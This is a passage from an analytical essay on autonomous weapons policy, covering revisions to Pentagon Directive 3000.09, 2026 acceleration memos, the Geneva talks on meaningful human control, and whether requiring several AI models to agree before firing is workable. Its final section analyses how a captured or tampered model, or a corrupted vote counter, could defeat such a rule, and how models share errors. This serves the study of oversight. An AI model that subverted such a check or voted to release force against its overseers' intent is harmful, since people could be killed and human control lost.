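Other changes made the directive stricter. A service can no longer avoid the review because its autonomous weapon also has a semi-autonomous mode. Officials must review an approved weapon again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change so much that the approval no longer fits. The 2023 version also calls for a written record of each decision that a weapon is exempt. These rules make it harder to get approval for a restricted weapon and then add automatic fire in a software update.

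### When a weapon cannot finish as intended

Under both versions, if a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time its commander and operator intended, it must stop or get more input from the operator before continuing. The 2023 version extends this rule to geographic area and other limits.

Suppose a commander sends an autonomous drone to destroy a mobile radar within 30 minutes and inside a 10 km by 10 km square. If time runs out or the radar leaves the square, the drone must break off the attack or ask a human whether to continue. If nobody answers, it must hold fire.

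Until the drone reaches those limits, however, it can attack whatever its software classifies as the radar without anyone's approval. A commander could also set the limits at a week and an entire coastline, which would comply with the rule but make it nearly useless. Because the rule only keeps a weapon within its commander's intentions, it helps against malfunctions but not against a commander who intends to misuse the weapon, which is the danger a concurrence rule is supposed to address.

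The 2012 version had a separate clause on lost communications for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. If the link weakened or failed, the weapon was not allowed to select and engage targets that an authorised human operator had not already selected. This was the closest either version came to requiring human approval of targets, and it made holding fire on new targets the default when the operator could not respond. The 2023 version omits the clause.

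Its removal had a limited effect because the clause was only a condition for skipping the senior review. Even in 2012, the three officials could have approved a drone that chose new targets after losing its link. Under the 2023 definitions, a drone with such a mode is autonomous and generally needs the same review. But the directive no longer states plainly what a semi-autonomous drone must do when its link fails, so an engineer has to work that out from the definitions. The war in Ukraine has since shown why armed forces might want drones that keep fighting through jamming, but the 2023 text doesn't give that as the reason for dropping the clause.

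### Three officials who must all agree

The senior review requires officials to agree, much as a concurrence rule would require models to agree. Before formal development, a weapon needs the approval of the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Any one of the three can block the weapon. According to a flow chart in the directive, the department does not develop or field the weapon if they never agree.

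At the first review, the officials verify that the design allows for appropriate human judgement, accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and limits the chance and consequences of failure. They also check that the sponsors have planned realistic tests. At the second review, they examine the test results and check whether operators can understand the controls and whether engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Lawyers must examine the weapon before each decision.

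All this happens during procurement, usually months or years before anyone fires the weapon in combat. The reviewers are therefore not under the pressure that the captain of the Vincennes faced, and they have time to look for information that the weapon's sponsors did not supply. But like the officers who draft Aegis doctrine, they cannot see what the weapon will eventually fire at, and a single approval covers every shot by every copy of the weapon.

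The three officials are also less independent than they appear. The same working group supports all three, so a mistake in its analysis could mislead them all. They also serve under the same secretary of defense, whose department can rewrite the directive. The review may well catch an unreliable weapon, but it would be a weak defence against a secretary or president who wanted a reliable weapon for an illegitimate purpose.

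The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The 2012 version named the three reviewers together as the people who could request a waiver, which suggests that all three had to ask. In the 2023 version, any one of four officials may ask. One official and the deputy secretary can therefore clear a weapon that would normally need three approvals, even if the other reviewers object. The 2012 version also did not allow a waiver of the legal review. The 2023 version drops that exception, but a separate part of the directive, which the waiver does not cover, still requires the services to conduct legal reviews.

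There appears to be no public count of the weapons the officials have approved or refused, or of the waivers the deputy secretary has granted. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon. In June 2026 the department was still saying little about the matter, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. Even a count of zero would be hard to interpret, because the services might be avoiding weapons that need the review or designing weapons to fit the exemptions. The services make the first judgement about whether a weapon needs the review, and can ask the working group for advice.

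### Claims that a human is always in the loop

Officials have asked for less human approval, but they have also assured the public that it is universal. In 2020, General O'Shaughnessy asked for a human on the loop instead of in it. In June 2026, a Defense Department official told NOTUS that, under Directive 3000.09, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

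The directive does not contain the phrase "in the loop," and it provides for weapons that choose their own targets. The official may have meant that a person always decides to activate the weapon and answers for the results. That claim about responsibility is defensible, but O'Shaughnessy clearly meant something narrower. If policy had required a human in the loop in his sense, automatic fire from a Phalanx would have violated it.

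Loose use of the phrase can mislead legislators into believing that the Pentagon already requires human approval of each target. They would then have little reason to propose such a rule, and may not notice when officials relax the rules that do exist.

### From seconds to months

In 2026 Pentagon leaders began to apply the speed argument, that a rival who drops human approval will win, to approving weapons as well as individual shots. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), a secondary name the Defense Department has used since September 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Under the heading "Speed Wins", he told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" because, he argued, military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future.

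The arithmetic of missile defence does not support that move. A ship may not have 15 seconds to spare for an approval, but 15 more weeks of review do not reduce the time available to stop any particular missile. The delay leaves troops without a better weapon for 15 weeks. In a war, that can do serious harm, depending on how good the weapon is and how fast the enemy is improving. Hegseth does not estimate that harm in his memo.

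Although the memo does not name Directive 3000.09, Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* took it to imply that the department would reassess earlier restraints. A new monthly "Barrier Removal Board" supports that reading, because it can waive any requirement that is not in a statute, and the senior review is only in a directive. The under secretary for research and engineering, one of the three reviewers before development, is in charge of setting up the board. Read literally, the memo would let a body created by one reviewer remove the need for the other two to agree. But the department could decide that the directive's own waiver clause, which leaves the decision to the deputy secretary, takes priority.

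The memo's schedule for updates could conflict with the directive too. Hegseth wants the latest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, while the directive requires a new review when a weapon's algorithms change so much that the old approval no longer covers them. An autonomous weapon that relied on a commercial model might need a new review several times a year. Reviewers would have to work much faster or approve a series of future models before seeing them.

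Hegseth made a similar argument about counter-drone weapons in a memo dated 28 September. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* that he told approval authorities to treat delays as operational risks. He wanted quicker decisions on radio frequencies and safety reviews, and a single process that would cut the time for authorising tested systems from months to days or weeks. In his November memo, which updates this one, he tells officials to record delays as a "risk of inaction".

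The 2023 directive contains a milder form of the same idea. It says that reducing the risk of failure means bringing it to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, not "never engaging targets". That is reasonable, since a defence that never fires also gets people killed. The autumn memos go further by recording the danger of delay each time it occurs.

Vincent does not report any change to the rules for automatic fire, but the memos may still affect it indirectly. Supervised weapons that defend bases against drones are obvious candidates for the time-critical exception. An exempt weapon needs only the department's ordinary approvals, which Hegseth wants to speed up.

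### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and called for a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, describes this as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. That is a slight overstatement, because the 2012 version required the department to reissue, cancel or recertify the directive within five years. The yearly cycle is still a significant change because officials will be able to correct mistakes sooner, though opponents of a safeguard will also have a chance each year to remove it.

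The revision has to fit the memorandum's general policy, which includes removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and keeping AI systems reliable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which in Baum and Laux's terms is the corrective role of a person on the loop. A weapon could meet this definition if a person had only a veto. The memorandum's only reference to human oversight of AI is an accusation that competitors have little regard for it.

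The memorandum also requires AI systems to respect the chain of command, which it defines as the succession of people who exercise authority to accomplish a lawful objective. It gives no one outside that chain a role in judging whether an objective is lawful. An AI weapon that met this requirement would not act on its own, but it might still obey an unlawful order from the top.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, objected to the 90-day deadline in a letter to Hegseth dated 12 June. Gallego (2026) questioned whether the department had analysed how a quick revision might endanger American troops. He warned that an enemy could manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into killing friendly soldiers or local civilians, so that the host country would expel American forces. His six questions covered friendly fire, civilian harm and what the department had told its allies.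 He did not ask directly whether a person would have to approve each target. He had received no reply when NOTUS reported on the letter a week later.

The deadline passed on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the revised directive or what it would say. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has started to organise an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo set near-term deadlines for that work (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

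Outside the government, much of the argument about the revision has concerned definitions. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for an update instead. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that combines sensor data, chooses targets and assigns drones to them, because the decision to strike is increasingly made in that software rather than in the drone. The directive currently excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so a program that only recommends targets can avoid the senior review, even if the officer accepts every recommendation.

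The effect of the CSIS proposal would depend on which of its wordings the Pentagon adopted. Its formal definition covers only software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, which would still exclude a program that makes recommendations. But CSIS also writes that its proposal would extend the directive to any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That would plausibly include an AI model that votes on whether to release force under a concurrence rule, in which case the model itself would need approval from three officials.

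### What Congress might put into law

Committee versions of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 include provisions on autonomous weapons policy, according to LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI. The Senate's text, as NOTUS describes it, would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI unless the process incorporates "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also turn some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law and require the Pentagon to report to Congress on incidents involving autonomous weapons. The bill had not yet reached the Senate floor when NOTUS published its report.

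A statute would be harder to remove than a directive, because Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could not waive it and a new secretary could not rewrite it. But NOTUS points out that the bill does not detail what human judgement would involve. Congress would protect the phrase but leave the Pentagon to define it. The requirement to report incidents may be more useful, because it would give outsiders some of the information about autonomous weapons that they now lack.

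Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the revision because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he thinks Congress could usefully write the central role of human decisions into law. His argument about reliability is persuasive when it comes to accidents, since no commander wants a weapon that shoots down friendly aircraft. It is less reassuring about human approval, because the more reliable a weapon becomes, the easier it is to argue that nobody needs to approve its shots.

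### Whether there was a rule to erode

DoD Directive 3000.09 never contained a general rule requiring human approval, although the wider exemptions, the easier waiver and the missing clause on lost communications may seem to show the demand for speed gradually eroding one. In 2012 the directive already allowed supervised weapons to fire without approval in urgent defence, and it allowed other autonomous weapons if three officials agreed. Phalanx had been in service for 32 years by then. Human approval of each shot was a common practice, and crews could select it as a mode on some weapons, but the Pentagon did not require it for every weapon.

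The clause on lost communications is the best evidence on the other side. It did require a human to have selected the target for one class of weapon, and the department dropped it just over ten years later. But the officials could always approve exceptions to the clause, and the department more likely dropped it because of jamming than because of reaction time.

The directive is better evidence about a requirement for several parties to agree than about what speed does to a strict requirement for human approval, which the United States has never had as a general rule. The senior review takes place long before any missile is in the air, so a few seconds make no difference to it. Even so, it began with an exemption for urgent defence and a waiver for urgent need. A decade later the Pentagon extended the exemption to cases that need not be urgent and let a single official request the waiver.

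## Speed in the international talks on meaningful human control

Since 2014, diplomats in Geneva have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts or bans particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Campaigners wanted the talks to produce a treaty requiring "meaningful human control", which sounds stricter than the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment". The latest drafts call for human control but don't require a person to approve each target, perhaps partly because of the argument about speed.

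### Control over individual attacks

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy by the British campaign group Article 36. The government had promised that weapons would "always be under human control". But in 2011 its Ministry of Defence had written that it would be "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports targets to one that fires without human approval, and that this could be legal. Article 36 replied that the promise meant little until the government explained how much control was enough, since a person always sets some of a weapon's parameters.

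The group proposed three requirements. The people planning an attack need adequate information about the area, the weapon's effects and the reason an object has become a target. A human operator must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. The requirements applied to each individual attack, though one attack could include several targets.

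This standard is looser than keeping a human in the loop. Suppose a captain turns on a Phalanx gun when four missiles appear and turns it off two minutes later. The laws of war count defensive fire as an attack, so the captain has arguably started one attack on four targets with a positive action. That may meet the standard even though the captain didn't approve any shot. If the captain leaves the gun on for a week, the same action covers engagements that nobody has considered.

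Article 36 discussed such guns, whose users claim to control them by understanding the sensors and limiting where and for how long the guns operate. The group complained that the government had no rule for setting these limits and warned of a slippery slope towards less control, though it didn't call the practice unlawful. Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013) records a British minister telling Parliament two months later that a few defensive systems could operate in automatic mode but that a person was always involved in setting the parameters, which Article 36 had already said was not enough.

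### The first meeting in Geneva

More than 80 countries attended the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons, in May 2014. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2014) states that most of those that spoke, including Britain, France and Germany, stressed meaningful human control over targeting and attack decisions. Five called for a ban. The United States referred to its own policy of "appropriate" human judgement. Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and had an interest in showing momentum. Governments could also easily support the phrase, because nobody had agreed on what it meant and most delegations were thinking of weapons that did not yet exist.

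France told the meeting that its concerns excluded existing automated and remotely controlled weapons. It associated autonomy with a lack of human supervision, unpredictable actions and an ability to adapt. A Phalanx in automatic mode isn't autonomous by that description. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, France and the United States also thought it was too early to define autonomous weapons. If existing air defences were outside the discussion, diplomats didn't have to decide whether anyone could control them in the seconds available.

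Some participants did raise speed. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, called humans "the weakest point in the kill chain" and said robots could be faster and smarter, though he supported a moratorium until states had agreed on definitions. Later that year, *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), listed questions that states would have to answer, including how people could keep meaningful control in a war between equally advanced opponents whose machines decided faster than people could follow or intervene.

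UNIDIR also observed that Aegis and Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, had been in service for some time with little objection to their autonomy. It cited Paul Scharre's point that many uncontroversial weapons would fail one set of minimum standards for control proposed at the May meeting. A strict standard would therefore have ruled out weapons that many of the governments at the meeting already owned.

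In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) argue that air defence systems have undermined the talks. They catalogued 28 of these systems and examined several fatal failures. They think decades of use have created an unspoken norm that a small role for the operator is acceptable, while diplomats have concentrated on future technology. They want a treaty to require that operators understand how the system chooses targets and know enough about the situation. It would also require that operators be able to question the machine's choice, which someone with five seconds could hardly do.

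They have strong evidence that operators of air defences often have little real control. The effect on the talks is harder to establish, because diplomatic documents contain little evidence of an unspoken norm. The best evidence is a paper in which one government openly cited these weapons.

### The American objection

That paper is the United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018). It defends "appropriate" as a deliberately flexible word and states that less human involvement may sometimes be more appropriate. Its examples are Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot, which it says hit incoming projectiles far faster and more accurately than a gunner working by hand. It adds that more such situations will probably arise as engineers improve autonomous functions, which makes air defence the first case of a trend rather than an exception.

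The speed of an autonomous weapon is best compared with that of a person approving a shot the computer has prepared, as in the Semi-Auto setting on Aegis ships. This kind of approval is much faster than manual control. The comparison with a gunner is misleading, because hardly anyone wants sailors to aim at missiles by hand.

Only one of the American paper's 56 numbered paragraphs makes the argument about reaction time. Most of its case against "human control" does not depend on how fast an engagement is. It argues that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve the machine's recommendations controls the weapon but exercises little judgement. Automation can take over basic tasks and leave the operator more time to think. A system that pulls a fighter jet away from the ground takes control from the pilot, yet does what the pilot wants. Commanders remain responsible for a weapon's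 use whether or not anyone steers it. The paper also objects that states interpret "human control" differently and that technical progress could soon make new standards obsolete.

Holbrook's and Horowitz's experiments support the point about the reflexive operator. That point is a reason to ask for more than a button press, but the United States instead concluded that governments should exchange good practices and review their own weapons, without setting new international standards.

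The United States took a similar approach outside the CCW in 2023, when it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 governments have endorsed the declaration, which has no legal force. It calls for testing, training and the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways, but does not require a person to approve each target.

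### Limits set before activation

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, proposed a stricter approach in 2021. It wanted states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to limit the types of target for all others, as well as the duration, area and scale of their use. It also wanted humans to supervise these weapons and be able to intervene in time. Humans would exercise most of this control before an engagement begins.

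If a ship's gun is allowed to fire only for ten minutes, far out at sea, and only at objects flying faster than any airliner, the captain can judge in advance nearly everything it might hit. Nobody then has to make that judgement in the last few seconds. The captain could not judge this in advance if the gun operated for a month outside a busy port. Even with tight limits, a supervisor has little time to intervene during a missile attack. When a missile is five seconds away, the supervisor may be able to stop the next shot but probably not the current one.

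The reason for moving control earlier is mainly legal. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a law professor at the University of Exeter, explains the reasoning in a recent ICRC position paper. The ICRC holds that people may not delegate legal judgements about an attack to machines. Since an autonomous weapon chooses its target after activation, its users must make those judgements before activating it and be satisfied that every strike it might carry out would be lawful.

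Sari thinks this is impossible. The law requires an attacker to verify the particular object under attack, and knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish whether a sensor has found a launcher or an ice-cream van. Unless the machine does part of the verification, no weapon that selects its own targets can be lawful. He rejects returning the decision to a person at that stage because it would slow the attack and be "operationally self-defeating".

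This is the speed argument again, and Sari gives no figures for it. It is convincing for a missile a few seconds from a ship, but less so for the radar-hunting Harpy drone, one of his own examples, where the main obstacle is that the drone has no link to an operator. Sari also describes a weapon that breaks off whenever an engagement would raise a legal question it cannot handle. That would make the weapon less useful, but it would hold fire by default, without anyone having to answer in time.

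### From principles to a draft

In 2019 the CCW's members adopted eleven nonbinding guiding principles. Under them, people remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons, and interaction between people and machines should ensure that any use is lawful. That interaction can take various forms and occur at various stages of a weapon's life. The principles do not include the term "meaningful human control" or specify whether anyone must be able to approve or stop a shot.

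In 2023 the members told a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) to formulate, by consensus, elements of a possible agreement. Its Dutch chair produced a series of drafts. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft dated 18 December 2025, says that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the weapons' use and effects lawful. It lists measures that states "should" take, including limits on target types, duration, area and "number of engagements". It would also keep a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention.

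This is much more specific than the 2019 principles and close to the ICRC's position, but further from Article 36's because the draft does not tie control to individual attacks. The draft also no longer uses the word "meaningful." UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event during the group's last session in 2026 with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

The draft's wording on intervention is weak. Under it, states should ensure that a weapon can be "deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate self-destruct" or similar mechanisms. Because of the "and/or", a drone that destroyed itself after 20 minutes would comply even if nobody could deactivate it before then. The draft also doesn't define "timely".

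Successive drafts added some safeguards and dropped others. A November 2024 version would have prohibited the use of weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By December 2025, the draft instead provided that states should ensure control, though it still banned using weapons whose effects they could not anticipate and limit. In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch objected that the new version did not make clear that a lack of control warranted a ban. It also asked the group to restore a clause requiring the weapons' effects to be predictable and explainable to those responsible for their use.

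Similar wording was back by July 2026, when the chair circulated a draft of the group's report. But the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) pointed out that a restriction on targets had disappeared. The ICRC wanted to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. Unlike a tank, which remains a military target, a civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying ordinary passengers by the time a weapon finds it.

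The need for speed in air defence cannot explain this deletion. An incoming missile is military by nature, so the restriction would still have allowed automatic fire against missiles. The restriction would have constrained attacks on buses, buildings and roads, for which a military usually has more time.

The ICRC also asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly because police or security forces might use them. A similar fear motivates a concurrence rule, that a leader could turn automated forces on the population. The draft addresses the use of these weapons in armed conflict, so it would do little to restrain a leader who used them to put down a protest.

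### The decision of November 2026

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can cause death by identifying, selecting and engaging a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Phalanx in automatic mode probably qualifies because it could shoot down a crewed aircraft, although one could argue that a gun used only against missiles does not.

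In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari calls the formula a mixed success. Earlier drafts covered only parts "functionally integrated" with a weapon, but the final wording covers parts "operating together". He argues that in a network where any of several sensors might find a target for any of several launchers, it may be impossible to determine in advance which combination counts as the weapon. The same uncertainty would affect any rule that required approval before "the weapon" fired.

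By then more than 70 states supported the group's work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regretted that the report did not reflect all the group's progress, but considered it a sufficient foundation.

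On 21 November the CCW's members agreed to start developing rules. Experts have two years to draft them, and the members did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that the United States had proposed taking five years to reach a nonbinding agreement. The CCW decides by consensus, so one opponent can block a proposal that has 70 supporters.

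### How much speed mattered

Speed helped to determine where the talks began, because governments already relied on automatic air defences and few wanted a standard that would outlaw them. After that, opposition from a few powerful states under a consensus rule probably did more than speed to weaken the result. In March 2026, Reuters reported in ThePrint that Russia and the United States opposed new binding rules because they considered existing law sufficient. That objection applies to slow weapons as much as to fast ones. The December draft didn't require approval of each shot and left room for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems", so it could have accommodated missile defence.

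Disputes over definitions also took up much time. The group removed the word "identify" from its description of the weapons in May 2025 and put it back in December. Some of this difficulty is genuine. Sari, who wants workable rules, would rather leave "context-appropriate" human control undefined than have states adopt a poor definition. But a government that does not want a treaty also benefits from a long argument about words, and readers cannot tell from its papers whether it cares more about the definition or the delay.

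Verification seems to have had less influence on the wording. UNIDIR asked in 2014 how anyone could confirm that a weapon out of contact had stopped operating autonomously. The December 2025 draft does not address this question. It includes each state's own investigations and a voluntary exchange of practices, but no inspections. The 2018 American paper did not cite the difficulty of checking compliance as a reason to reject new standards.

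Speed may still matter more than these documents suggest. A government that fears a faster rival, as Bob Work did in 2016, might not want to say so in Geneva and might instead argue that existing law is enough. Being unable to verify a rival's restraint would make that fear worse. The next two years offer a partial test. If the experts draft a clear exemption for defence against missiles and rockets, and Russia and the United States still refuse binding rules for everything else, the few seconds available for missile defence cannot be their main reason for refusing.

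## How long AI models take to agree and how often they fail to

A concurrence rule can make a defender miss the chance to fire if the models answer too late or if they disagree. Faster hardware helps only with the delay. How often the models disagree depends on how accurate they are and whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

### Waiting for the slowest model

Three models that receive a question at the same moment can work in parallel, so they take as long as the slowest one. If each model answers before the deadline 99% of the time and their delays are independent, all three answer in time in 97% of cases (0.99³), and at least two do in 99.97%. Requiring unanimity therefore roughly triples the risk of a late decision compared with using a single model. A two-of-three rule nearly removes that risk, provided the two models that answer agree.

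Delays often have a common cause, though. If all three models run on one overloaded server or depend on one jammed link, they will tend to be late together. All three would then answer in time more than 97% of the time, but the two-of-three rule would lose most of its advantage.

Small vision models, which find and label objects in an image, are fast. Many public tests of them on Nvidia's Jetson boards, computers that a drone can carry, come from farming and aerial photography. *Resource-Constrained UAV-Based Weed Detection for Site-Specific Management on Edge Devices* (2026) found that most models took 10 to 20 milliseconds per image on one of the faster boards. In *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026), two detectors took 31 and 41 milliseconds on a cheaper board. Timing varied by well under a millisecond in *Hardware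 Utilization and Inference Performance of Edge Object Detection Under Fault Injection* (2026), so waiting for the slowest of three similar models would add little delay.

Such figures can leave out some of the processing time. *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026), a study of fruit detection, distinguishes a model's own running time from the total time, which includes reading and decoding the image. But even if the whole process took 100 milliseconds, a missile at 850 m/s would fly only 85 metres.

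Large language models are slower. The research group Epoch AI timed how long OpenAI's models took to begin a one-word reply with their reasoning switched off. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol took one or two seconds when the input was 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) and about 15 to 17 seconds when it was 850,000. Epoch suspects that much of the variation between requests came from queues and routing in the data centre, which a model aboard the ship would avoid.

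Reasoning adds much more time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has a latency of 51 seconds at its second-highest effort setting and 245 seconds at its highest, according to Artificial Analysis' *Anthropic*. Artificial Analysis measured 2.27 seconds for the earlier Fable 5.1 at low effort. The fastest model in its *Comparison of Models* was a small model, Tiny Aya Global, at 0.19 seconds.

| Who or what answers | Time | Distance a missile at 850 m/s covers |
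|---|---|---|
| Small vision model on a fast Jetson board | 0.01–0.02 s | 9–17 m |
| Tiny Aya Global | 0.19 s | 160 m |
| GPT-6 Sol, 50,000 tokens, no reasoning | 1.3 s | 1.1 km |
| Claude Fable 5.1, low effort | 2.3 s | 1.9 km |
| Person, quick approval | 5 s | 4.3 km |
| Person, typical manual decision | 15 s | 13 km |
| GPT-6 Sol, 850,000 tokens, no reasoning | 17 s | 15 km |
| Claude Fable 5.2, highest effort | 245 s | 208 km |

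Models fast enough for missile defence perform narrow tasks. A vision model can detect within 20 milliseconds that an object looks like a missile, but it cannot judge whether an order to send armed drones to a parliament building is lawful. A language model could assess such an order. This might take minutes, but that much time would usually be available. Computing delay is therefore a serious obstacle only if the rule requires a difficult judgement about every shot.

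### What unanimity costs

Disagreement between models can prevent fire at a real threat, not just delay it. Suppose each of three models recognises 95% of real threats and wrongly approves fire at 2% of harmless objects, and their errors are independent. Under unanimity, they approve fire at 0.95³, or 85.7%, of threats. Under a two-of-three rule, they approve fire at 0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05, or 99.3%. They wrongly approve fire at 0.02³, or 0.0008%, of harmless objects under unanimity and about 0.12% under two-of-three.

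Out of 10,000 real threats, a single model would miss 500, a unanimity rule about 1,430 and a two-of-three rule about 70. Out of 10,000 harmless objects, a single model would approve fire at 200 and the two-of-three rule at 12, while unanimity would probably approve none. The two-of-three rule therefore makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single model, whereas unanimity has very few false alarms but misses many threats. If four missiles arrive together, unanimity approves fire at all four only 54% of the time, compared with 97% for two-of-three.

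The drawback of two-of-three is that two captured models can fire the weapon. If only one is captured and always votes yes, a mistake by either of the other two is enough to release force, so the system fires at 4% of harmless objects, twice the rate of a single honest model deciding alone. Under unanimity, the same captured model would raise the rate only to 0.04%. If the captured model always votes no, two-of-three still approves fire at 90% of threats, but unanimity approves none.

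Voting also helps only if the models are usually right. In a 1962 analysis of computers with three copies of each part, Lyons pointed out that redundancy greatly improves a system that is already reliable but may harm one that isn't. If a new disguise reduces each model's recognition rate to 40%, the rate under the two-of-three rule is 35%. Lyons also allowed for faults in the circuit that counts the votes. In a weapon, the vote counter would be an obvious target, since someone who can tamper with it doesn't need to corrupt any of the models.

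### Programs that fail on the same tests

These figures depend on the models making their errors independently. Software engineers have tested a similar assumption since the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system accepts the output that most versions produce. If the versions fail independently, two will rarely fail on the same input.

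Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They used a missile defence program that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a version without discussing it with the others. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random tests and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

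Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two tests, eight versions failed at once. Four programmers wrongly assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles. Others overlooked one of the ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson attributed these errors to the difficulty of the mathematics rather than to the specification. A failure meant any error among 241 results, only one of which was the launch decision, so these counts don't measure mistaken launches.

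A later analysis by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how people develop the software would do little to prevent shared failures. Researchers have returned to the question because AI can now write many versions cheaply. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to coding agents using models from several companies and tested 48 of the resulting programs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected. Many made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them.

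Voting still reduced failures. The average program failed 387 tests, while the average trio, deciding by majority, failed 131. But one program failed 10,469 tests. Without it, the average for single programs would be about 173, and the gain from voting would be much smaller. Majority voting is good at overruling one bad program but poor at catching a mistake that two of the three share. This is encouraging if the main worry is a single captured model, as long as the other models don't share a weakness.

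*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 224 problems and twelve models. Voting among three programs produced 43% of the improvement in reliability that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. The share was less than 30% when the same model wrote all the programs.

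### Language models that share mistakes

Models also share mistakes when they answer questions themselves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. When two models both got a question wrong in one multiple-choice set, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

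One pair of models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were directly related. So a buyer who chose models from different brands might still not get separately built ones.

The 60% figure doesn't apply to a vote on whether to fire. If the only answers are yes and no, two models that are both wrong must agree, so the useful measure is how often they are wrong at the same time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three rival companies. The models had to judge which of two AI responses was better, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always err together. They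 made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would have.

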